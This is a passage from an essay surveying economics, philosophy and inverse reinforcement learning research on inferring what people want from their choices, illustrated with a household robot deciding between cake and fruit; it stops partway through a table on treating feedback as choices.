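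Davidson and Dennett therefore give designers a good reason to adopt the premise that Armstrong and Mindermann say designers need. If a robot worked towards the opposite of everything a person pursued, nobody would say it was serving that person's wants. But the designers would still have to build this meaning of "want" into the robot, and the robot couldn't use it to work out which desserts were mistakes.

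### Preferences defined by choice

Economists had their own reasons for connecting preference to rational behaviour. In the 1930s, they explained what people bought by the utility, or satisfaction, that it gave them, but nobody could observe utility. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson proposed doing without it. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, economists now say that they have revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson required only that they do not also reveal the opposite preference. If x₁ is the basket bought at prices p₁, and x₂ is a different one bought at prices p₂, then

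if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, then p₂·x₂ < p₂·x₁

If the person could have bought the second basket when they chose the first, the rule requires that they could not afford the first when they chose the second. The following shopper breaks this rule.

| Week | Price of a cake | Price of a bag of fruit | What the person buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | 4 cakes, 2 bags of fruit | £10 | £8 |
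| 2 | £1 | £2 | 2 cakes, 4 bags of fruit | £10 | £8 |

In each week, the person could have bought the other week's basket and had £2 left over. No fixed ranking of the baskets can explain both purchases if the person always prefers to have more. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a converse, that if a finite record of purchases contains no such contradictions, including indirect ones that run through several baskets, then some utility function explains all of it.

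On this view, whatever a person chooses counts as what they prefer. This makes rationality testable, but only as consistency, and it excludes the reversed account by definition. The disadvantage is that a consistent person can never be mistaken about what to choose. If Smith bought chocolate every time he saw it, he would count as preferring chocolate with hives to no chocolate. On a strict reading, none of the ten evenings in the kitchen could count as a slip either.

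### Choices that do not serve the chooser

Amartya Sen challenged this approach in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that economists used a single ranking to represent what a person chooses, what is good for that person and what they think they ought to do. He called someone who had only one ranking for all three a "rational fool".

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about others. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also helps you. In commitment, you act because you think something is right, even though you expect another available action to leave you better off. The standard theory can explain sympathy but not commitment, because people acting from commitment choose what is worse for them without making a mistake.

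He illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this was unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since he has it. The first boy's complaint makes sense if he would have taken the small apple out of politeness. An observer who saw him take it might have concluded that he liked small apples.

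Sen later showed that good manners can also make choices look inconsistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. These choices would be inconsistent if the guest cared only about having an apple, because a second apple doesn't make the first more worth having. But the guest doesn't want to take the last one, and an observer has to know about this rule of politeness to tell that the choices are reasonable.

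The philosopher Daniel Hausman partly defends the economists. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he treats a preference as a person's overall comparison of two options, taking into account everything they think relevant, including duty. By this definition, the boy who takes the small apple does prefer to take it. An observer who knows what a person believes can then infer their preferences from their choices, but can't assume that what they prefer is best for them. A robot would still have to find out why someone made a choice. In the kitchen, the person might take fruit on three evenings to leave the last slice of cake for a guest, even though cake would have been better for them every time. A robot that took this as a preference for fruit would buy more fruit instead of the second cake the person needed.

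### No rational chooser inside

Behavioural economists accept that people make many mistakes, and some try to work out what people would have chosen without those mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this practice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). To purify preferences, an economist identifies the errors that influenced people's choices, subtracts their effects and treats the result as what people really want. For example, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 that doctors correct patients' answers about risky treatments for the usual distortions in how people respond to losses and probabilities. The program that Evans and colleagues used to infer a diner's preferences similarly removes the effect of temptation.

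According to Infante and colleagues, this practice assumes that every person contains a perfectly rational agent, surrounded by a psychological shell that interferes with its decisions. They object that nobody has explained how this inner agent works or where it gets its consistent preferences. Psychologists explain choices by processes such as attention, memory and emotion. These processes produce the choices, and there is no reason to think they distort a better set of preferences underneath.

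Infante and colleagues' main argument uses a cafeteria that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made famous, where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. They imagine a customer with ordinary human feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, whom they call SuperReasoner, and ask whether the position of the food could still affect this customer's choice. A cake at the front of the counter might look more appealing than the same cake at the back, so the customer might want it more. This need not involve a false belief or a mistake in reasoning. Good reasoning can help people get what they want, but it need not determine which of two desires they should have. A person who made no errors might therefore still want cake in one arrangement and fruit in another.

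On this view, the person has no hidden preference for the robot to discover. They wanted cake on seven of the ten evenings and fruit on the other three. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. A robot that followed this proposal would keep both foods in the house and let the person choose.

The economist B. Douglas Bernheim denies that the study of mistakes needs an inner rational agent. In 2009 he and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard that uses only choices. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Anyone applying the standard first excludes any choice where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim's *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) defends this general approach against Sugden. Bernheim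 accepts that people may form their preferences at the moment of choice and that these may vary with the circumstances.

In the kitchen example, which food counts as better depends on why the person took the cake. If all ten evenings count, neither food is unambiguously better, because the person chose both. If the bread bin hid the fruit on the seven evenings of cake, the economist can exclude those evenings, since the person did not know that fruit was available. On the remaining three they always took fruit, so fruit is better. But if they could see the fruit and gave in to a craving, they understood their options, and the economist must count those evenings. Bernheim and Rangel's standard therefore works well when people are mistaken about the facts. When people give in to temptation, it often does not settle which option is better, and Infante and colleagues would say that there may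 be no better option.

### Standards in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, extends these doubts to the whole project of aligning AI with what people want. It criticises the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying those preferences as fully as possible, and that AI alignment should aim to match them.

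They object to expected utility maximisation both as a description of people and as a standard of rationality. As a description, it leaves out the reasons behind a preference. Two people might both prefer fruit to cake, one for the sake of their health and the other because their religion forbids an ingredient in the cake, and a number attached to "fruit" represents neither reason. People may also hold values that they cannot measure on a single scale, in which case no utility function describes them accurately. As a standard of rationality, it is not compulsory, since someone can have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. It also does not rule out unacceptable preferences, since a perfectly consistent person might want to hurt somebody.

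Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want machines to consider preferences, but they suggest richer models of how people decide, including ones based on limited mental resources, and ways of representing several values without combining them into one number. Their main proposal is that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, much as people expect doctors and teachers to follow the standards of their professions. Everyone the system affects should help negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would then help its user within limits that other people could also accept, and different systems could follow different standards.

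For a household robot, the standards might include respecting the person's own decisions about food, telling them when there is fruit behind the bread bin, and not hiding the cake unless asked to. A robot could follow these standards without deciding whether seven evenings of cake were a mistake. But it would still need to make inferences about the person to know whether they have noticed the fruit and to decide what to buy when they give no instructions.

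Later work has tried to make the proposal more precise. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Sydney Levine, Matija Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and others, proposes that AI systems estimate what everyone affected would agree to, since real negotiation would take far too long. The systems would use quick rules for routine cases and reason more carefully when the stakes are high. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and others, calls for "thick models of value" that separate lasting values from passing preferences and apply to institutions as well as machines. Zhi-Xuan helped to write both papers, so they develop the original view more than they independently support it.

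Both also raise the question of rationality again. A machine must make assumptions about how people would reason in a negotiation to estimate what they would agree to. To separate a lasting value from a passing preference, it must decide which of a person's choices express what they care about. A robot that bought fruit because the person valued their health would treat the cake as a lapse, just as an economist who purified the person's preferences might.

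## How much harm a wrong assumption does

In every approach so far, the robot has some model of how people choose, even if it only uses the model to estimate what they would agree to. That model will never match a real person exactly, a problem researchers call misspecification. If a roughly correct model leads to a roughly correct goal, designers can expect the robot to become more helpful as they improve the model. But if a tiny mismatch can lead to a completely wrong goal, a robot could predict someone's behaviour very well and still work against them.

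Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support both answers. The theorems are compatible because they measure error differently, and because some describe typical cases while others describe the worst case.

### Simulating biased people

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan measured the harm with simulated people. They did not use real people because real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, and because nobody has independent access to what they want, so a researcher could not check the robot's answer.

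A perfect planner works out the value of each situation with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ given s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The value of state s is what the person can expect from the best available action, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, s′. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part of this equation at a time.

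| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Weight actions by the Boltzmann formula | Chooses noisily |
| Probabilities | Exaggerate or flatten the differences between them | Overestimates or underestimates their control over events |
| Probabilities | Give extra weight to good or bad outcomes | Is an optimist or a pessimist |
| Reward | Shrink large rewards and reweight losses | Has "prospect bias", which includes aversion to losses |
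| Adding up rewards | Use the largest reward instead of the sum | Cares about the peak of an experience and ignores its length |
| Looking ahead | Lower γ, stop after a few steps, or discount hyperbolically | Has one of three kinds of short-sightedness |

The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states carried a reward, each with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. A program used 3, 15 or 30 steps of the person's behaviour to infer the reward function, applying Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers gave the program the type and strength of the person's bias, and scored it by the probability it finally assigned to the true reward function.

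Every departure from rationality except prospect bias made the person's goal easier to infer at some strength, as long as the program saw enough behaviour. At other strengths, especially the extremes, the same biases often made inference harder. The researchers had expected a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from, but with 30 steps of behaviour the easiest was an optimist, followed by someone who underestimated their control over events.

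### Why a mistake can reveal more

A driving simulation shows how a bias can help an observer infer someone's goals. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling more slowly, without losing speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the two cars however much they care about speed, so an observer can't tell from the merge how much they care. A short-sighted driver's choice does depend on how much they care. One who cares little also merges, but one who cares a lot considers only the progress available in the next moment and overtakes the car in front by leaving the road.

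Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four preferences for speed and told the program how far ahead the driver planned. The table shows the typical probability that the program gave to the true preference, converted from their scores. The last column shows the driving score of a second program, which estimated a single reward function and drove according to it. A score of 100 per cent is the best possible drive, and zero is driving straight on at a constant speed.

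| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability given to the true preference | Score when driving by the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | 44% | 98% |
| 7 | 25% | 86% |

With the most far-sighted driver, the first program did no better than guessing among four possibilities. The second program still drove fairly well, although it had the advantage of starting its search from the true rewards.

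The general explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much someone's policy π reveals about their reward function R:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R given π)

H(R) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward function, and H(R given π) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the policy. Suppose cake is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 more than fruit to the person in the kitchen. If they are perfectly rational, they take cake every evening in all five cases, and the robot learns nothing about which is true. If they are Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, they take cake on 73, 88, 95, 98 or 99 per cent of evenings, and a robot that watched for long enough could tell the cases apart. Chan and colleagues proved that there are cases where a rational person's policy reveals nothing about the reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy reveals it completely.

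The robot can infer the strength of the preference from these percentages only if it knows β. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting a bias in this way requires a precise model of it.

### Treating a bias as noise

They then gave the program the wrong model, which treated every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10. This did far more harm than any difference between one bias and another. In some cases, the program would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

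In the kitchen example, the robot that treated the person's choices of fruit as slips became 97 per cent sure that the person preferred cake. If the person really preferred fruit, the robot would have done better to stay at 50 per cent. In one of the researchers' examples, a short-sighted person on a small grid heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to consider. A program that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

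An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, the program did better than with the Boltzmann model when it knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, treating a person who looked only a few steps ahead as someone who discounted the future too steeply.

These findings look much worse than those of Shah and colleagues, who found that a robot could ignore biases and still earn most of the reward if people made no random errors. This is probably partly because the two studies used different measures. Shah and colleagues scored what a robot would earn by acting on the inferred goals. Chan and colleagues' main test scored the probability given to the exact reward function, which heavily penalises confident mistakes even if they would not change what the robot does. For example, a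 robot can be wrong about how much someone likes each of ten desserts and still serve the right one.

### When a better model guarantees a better goal

These experiments compared right models with wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the error in the goal grows with the error in the model. They describe the person's goal by a set of numbers, θ*, and suppose that the robot picks the numbers, θ̃, that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single state is

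Σₐ π*(a) × log(π*(a) / π̃(a))

π* is what the person does, and π̃ is what the model predicts for someone with the same goal. The divergence is zero if the two agree, and large if the person often does things to which the model assigns a low probability.

Their first theorem is discouraging. Take any problem in which actions vary continuously, any model and any set of observations. However small a divergence you allow, there is a possible person who stays within it in every state and for every goal, for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, and yet

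‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × max ‖θ − θ′‖²

The squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible goals.

For example, suppose the person can cut any amount of cake, and the robot sees them take the whole cake once. The robot infers that they love cake. In fact they want almost none, but have a fixation on a tiny range of sizes around the whole cake. The range is so narrow that they would hardly ever choose a size within it, so the fixation barely changes their overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the robot happened to see.

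Their second theorem excludes these cases with two conditions. Exactly one set of numbers must fit the observations best. The person's policy and the model must also both be strongly log-concave, which means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. Then

average ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

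The left side averages over the sets of observations the person might produce, and the right side averages over the states they visit. Halving the divergence halves the theorem's upper bound on the average error.

Log-concavity implies that once raising a number in θ starts to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. This is reasonable for simple tastes. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more attractive will not make them choose vanilla. But it can fail in ordinary planning. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is the best move when θ is low and when it is high, but not in between.

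They also derived limits on the divergence that particular biases can cause. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the model's is γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2|A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. A similar limit applies when the person has false beliefs about what their actions will do. These limits show that the harm disappears as the mismatch does, but they can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 200. For comparison, if a model predicts cake on 30 per cent of evenings and the person takes it on 70 per cent, the divergence is only 0.34.

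### Ten people and a lunar lander

The experimental results were more encouraging than the limits. Hong and colleagues simulated overconfident and short-sighted people in small mazes, and players of Lunar Lander who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning the game. In each case, a small divergence was accompanied by a small error in the inferred goal.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, with the landing pad in different places. They trained a network to imitate the players' combined behaviour and used it as the human policy. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. The robot had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour, using a series of models that mixed a near-perfect player with the imitation of the real ones. The more the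 model resembled the real players, the more accurate the robot's estimate became, and no small error in the model produced a wildly wrong estimate.

A great advantage of this test is that the researchers knew the players' goal, because the game set it. But the goal was a single number, the pad's horizontal position, which is far simpler than what someone wants from a household. The models also improved in an unusually convenient way, since each included more of the correct answer than the last. Designers who don't have the correct answer might fix one error and introduce another.

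### Which departures are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how a person may differ from the standard models before the robot infers the wrong goal. They give the robot unlimited data, so that it knows the person's policy perfectly. Let f be the robot's model, which turns each reward function into a policy, and let g be the way the person really chooses. If the person's true reward function is R*, the robot settles on some R_h for which

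f(R_h) = g(R*)

The researchers use two standards of success. The looser standard requires R_h and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, so that the robot can also pick whichever of two imperfect plans the person prefers.

| The robot's model | Gets the optimal policies right if the person | Gets the whole ranking right if the person |
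|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Is perfectly rational | No guarantee, even for a perfectly rational person |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes the best action most often in every state | Is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Maximises causal entropy, with any weight on randomness |

The maximum causal entropy model is the 2010 version of Ziebart's method, in which people value some randomness. Apart from trivially small problems, the perfect-rationality model tolerates no departures at all. The Boltzmann model is much more forgiving. It identifies the optimal policies correctly whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and, in every state s,

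argmaxₐ π(a given s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

For the robot to infer the person's preference correctly, the action they take most often must be the one that is best for them. If it is, it doesn't matter how often they slip or whether their slips follow the Boltzmann formula. If the person prefers cake but takes fruit on three of the ten evenings, for any reason, the robot will still correctly infer that cake is better. It will infer the same thing, wrongly, if they prefer fruit and usually give in to cake.

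Ranking all the foods correctly is harder. If the person's β differs between breakfast and the evening, a robot that assumes a constant β will still identify the better food at each meal, but it may misjudge how foods from different meals compare.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises this work as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. That is a fair description of the stricter standard, but it leaves out how many errors the Boltzmann model tolerates under the looser one. A wrong value of β is harmless even under the stricter standard. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a rescaling of the rewards and proves that the resulting loss is at most proportional to

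(β_person/β_robot − 1)²

If the robot's β is slightly wrong, the loss is very small. Value in this result includes randomness as well as reward, so the scale of the rewards makes some difference.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also proved that the robot must know the person's discount factor and the effects of actions exactly to guarantee even the right optimal policies. They presumed at first that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong result. A year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that this is not guaranteed.

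The later paper replaces the two standards with a distance, d, between reward functions. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that the orders are exactly opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, the error stays below ε exactly when the person's way of choosing has the form

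g(R) = f(t(R)), with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε for every R

Here t is a rule that replaces each reward function with another. For a wrong assumption to do little harm, the person must behave as the model predicts for somebody with a slightly different goal. A fruit-lover who gives in to cake fails this condition, because they behave as the Boltzmann model predicts for a cake-lover, whose goal is as far from theirs as possible.

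A wrong discount factor can cause trouble because a reward function can move rewards earlier or later without changing behaviour. Suppose a person can eat fruit at home, or walk to the bakery and then eat cake. The robot assumes a discount factor of 0.98. It compares two reward functions, which are the same except that the second adds 980 for walking to the bakery and subtracts 1,000 for eating the cake afterwards. Discounted by one step, the penalty is 0.98 × 1,000 = 980, so the additions cancel out and no behaviour could help the robot choose between the two. But if the person's discount factor is 0.99, the additions come to 980 − 990 = −10. If somebody later corrected the discount factor but kept the second reward function, the robot might advise the person never to go to the bakery.

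The closer the two discount factors are, the larger the strange payments must be to have this effect, but large enough payments always exist. Skalse and Abate proved that in any environment where actions matter, even the slightest error in the discount factor can leave the inferred goal at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. This holds for any model that ignores such shifts of reward, as all three standard models do.

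A wrong assumption about what actions do has the same effect. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. For example, one reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, someone who tries to go right always moves straight right, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours avoiding it.

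All these results describe the worst case, since a single problematic pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee. The robot in the bakery example has to allow for a person whose reward is 980 for a walk and minus 1,000 for a slice of cake. A prior that favoured simpler goals would make this very improbable. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the permitted reward functions might help, but designers would need to be sure they had not excluded the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) returns to both the ambiguity of rewards and the effect of wrong models.

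### Options the person never had

The robot can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

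The researchers tested this kind of mistake on four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person took the best path on their own list of options, and the robot interpreted the path using a different list. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. Reaching the goal square was worth 2. A negative number means the wrong list happened to help.

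| The robot's list of options | Could the person take the best path? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes some the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | 0.00 |
| Includes some the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns a loss into an equal gain, provided the person would choose the same path from either list. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is exactly zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

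The last row is much worse because the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone who dislikes sweet food has only two cakes in the house, and takes the less sweet one. If the robot assumes they chose between that cake, fruit and bread, it concludes that they love sugar, because they took the sweetest option on its list. If the list had also included the sweeter cake, the robot would at least have registered that they passed up something sweeter. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers lean towards long lists of options.

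The researchers mostly drew these lists at random, although people don't overlook things at random. They also tried one more realistic bias, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The best path avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so the person missed it and took a long path through lava. The robot assumed the person had considered the safe path and rejected it, and lost 0.67.

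### Beliefs and plans outside the record

Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe mistakes that can arise before the robot models how people choose. The robot may first have to decide what counts as an action. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, the blow might or might not be evidence of the pilot's values, and software that labels actions in videos will either count it as an action or leave it out without anyone noticing.

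The robot may also be wrong about what the person knew. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, the robot may infer that they wanted a walk. A doctor's decision can look like a mistake if the doctor saw something that nobody recorded. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make such decisions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation, although a small change might also make a real mistake appear optimal.

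Goals are even harder to infer from long-term plans. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only for noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

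Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99 per cent of their days correctly. A model that includes their plan could predict all of them, but a few small errors about the details would make it less accurate than the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a deeper theory does not always predict better in practice, in reply to the objection that a model with the right goal should also predict the details of the work better. For a long time, programs that treated sentences as plain strings of words predicted the next word better than programs built on grammar.

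The mistake becomes harmful when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the wrong model would predict that the person would carry on with the boring work, and a robot that relied on that prediction might not mention the shortcut. Such plans are hard to see in most of the available data. Websites usually record brief visits by many people, and even a long record of one person might show a student reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed.

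### Worst cases, averages and simulated people

| Finding | What it describes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a bias as noise can be worse than learning nothing (Chan and colleagues) | Average over random problems | Simulated people |
| A tiny bias can reverse the inferred goal (Hong and colleagues) | Worst case | Proof |
| The goal improves as the model does (Hong and colleagues) | Average, under two conditions | Proof, simulated people and ten players of one game |
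| A tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference (Skalse and Abate) | Worst case over all reward functions | Proof |
| A wrong list of options often costs nothing but can cost a lot (Freedman and colleagues) | Average over random lists | Simulated people |

The optimistic theorem and the pessimistic ones start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that one goal fits the behaviour best, which rules out the bakery example, where both reward functions fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that Hong and colleagues never established whether log-concavity is common.

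Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between the true and inferred rewards. Suppose fruit is worth 0.1 more than cake to the person in the kitchen, but a slight weakness for cake makes them take it on 52 per cent of evenings. A robot using the Boltzmann model with a β of 1 infers that cake is worth 0.08 more than fruit. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error, because the two values differ by only 0.18. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error, because the robot has reversed the ranking. They proved that such reversals are unavoidable for any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. If the robot only chooses dessert, though, the reversal does little harm, because always serving cake would leave the person only 0.1 worse off each evening than serving fruit.

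If fruit is worth 0.85 more than cake and the person still takes cake on 70 per cent of evenings, the robot makes the same kind of mistake, but the loss is more than eight times as large. The divergence used by Hong and colleagues is much larger for the strong weakness (about 0.34) than for the slight one (about 0.004), but calculating it requires knowing what the model would predict for the person's true goal. The robot can only check its predictions for the goal it has inferred, and in both cases these match the person's behaviour perfectly.

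## Whether other evidence can replace the assumption

A robot that cannot detect its mistake by watching a person might do better with other evidence. It could see how the person acts when circumstances change, ask questions, accept corrections or let the person teach it. All of these help, but the robot still needs a model of how people adapt, answer, correct or teach before it can learn anything from this evidence.

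### What perfect rationality leaves open

Even a robot that knew exactly how a person chooses could not always infer what they want. Rawat and Rust give the general form of the problem. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state. The reward function r(s, a) then leads to the same behaviour as

r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here β is the discount factor (γ in earlier formulas), not the rationality parameter, and E averages over the possible next states s′. Each step adds the discounted value of h in the next state and subtracts its value in the current one. Over a series of steps, each addition cancels the subtraction in the next step. Only −h for the starting state remains, which the person's actions cannot change.

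In the kitchen example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and eating the cake uses it up. Let h be 2 when there is cake in the house and 0 when there isn't.

| Action | Original reward | Reward after adding the terms in h |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the cake | 1 | −1 |
| Eat fruit and leave the cake | 0 | −0.2 |
| Buy a cake when there is none | 0 | 1.8 |
| Eat fruit when there is no cake | 0 | 0 |

One person likes eating cake. A second dislikes eating it but enjoys buying it, and eats each cake so that they can buy the next. The two would behave identically and make mistakes equally often. But if a bakery started replacing every cake as soon as it was gone, the first would keep eating cake and the second would switch to fruit.

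The reward log π(a given s), which always fits a person's choices perfectly, belongs to the same family. When the rationality parameter is 1, setting h to the person's own value function gives this reward. Under it, every state is equally good for the person, so they never need to look ahead.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved how far the ambiguity extends for someone who plans well but values some randomness. For any value function an observer picks, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy with those values. The example above has two states with two actions each, so there are four rewards to find. The policy supplies only two independent numbers, which leaves one unknown for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general states and actions.

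### An anchor, correct beliefs or a second environment

Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction in which the researchers set the value of giving up on a story to zero. In the kitchen, the robot could assume that eating fruit is always worth zero, which would exclude the person who dislikes cake.

This works only if the known value is right. Suppose the person feels slightly virtuous when they eat fruit while there is cake in the house, which makes the fruit worth 0.2 in that situation. A robot that assumed 0 would infer a reward of −1 for eating cake and 1.8 for buying a cake, as in the last column of the table. An error of 0.2 in the assumed value would become an error of 2 in the reward for eating cake, and the robot's predictions would still fit the person's behaviour perfectly.

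Another common assumption, which economists call rational expectations, is that people's beliefs are correct. The observer can then measure how often each action leads to each result and assume the person expects the same frequencies. This removes many unknowns, but it makes the rationality assumption stronger.

The third remedy is to observe the person in two environments. Cao and colleagues proved that this identifies the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, if the person's goals are the same in both but their actions have sufficiently different effects. In the kitchen example, it would be enough to watch the person before and after the bakery started delivering. A change in how much the person discounts the future can also be enough. Under certain conditions, so can a known end to the task, because behaviour changes as the end approaches. For some purposes, the robot need not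 resolve the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite studies showing that certain predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

All of these remedies assume that the person is rational. Observing the person in two environments partly tests this, because there may be no reward function that explains the behaviour in both. That would show that one of the robot's assumptions was false, but not which one. A consistent error could still pass the test. Someone who pursued the opposite of what they wanted in both environments would act like a rational person with the opposite goal, so a second environment does not remove the ambiguity that comes from an unknown planner.

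### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

An observer who knows a person's goal can use that person's behaviour to find out what they believe. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* with professional players, who presumably want to win. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If both players are choosing as well as they can against each other, all three directions should give the server the same chance of winning the game, but for most of the leading players the chances differed.

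The researchers calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing his serve directions better, if Djokovic did not adapt. A small gain on each point becomes a larger gain over a game because a game consists of several points. A player who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of games instead of 50.

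Anderson and colleagues then fitted models of servers who look ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the game. In most cases, the best model was one in which the server thinks only about the current point. These servers' choices were nearly optimal given their beliefs, but their beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses were wrong. The researchers therefore attribute the poor choices mainly to false beliefs, not to an inability to optimise.

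That conclusion also depends on a rationality assumption, because all three models describe servers who choose well given their beliefs. A player with correct beliefs and a habit of serving to one side might look much like one with mistaken beliefs. The study also gives reason for caution about assuming rational expectations, since if top professionals misjudge the serves they practise every day, an ordinary person may well misjudge how they will feel after eating cake.

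### Treating all feedback as choices

A robot can also learn from what people say and from how they react to it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers many kinds of feedback. The robot treats whatever the person did, c, as a choice from a set of options:

P(c given r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

This is the Boltzmann model again, with β as the rationality parameter. The sum covers everything the person could have done. A sentence or a push has no reward of its own, so r(c) is the reward for the robot behaviour that c stands for. The table applies the model to the kitchen.

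| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
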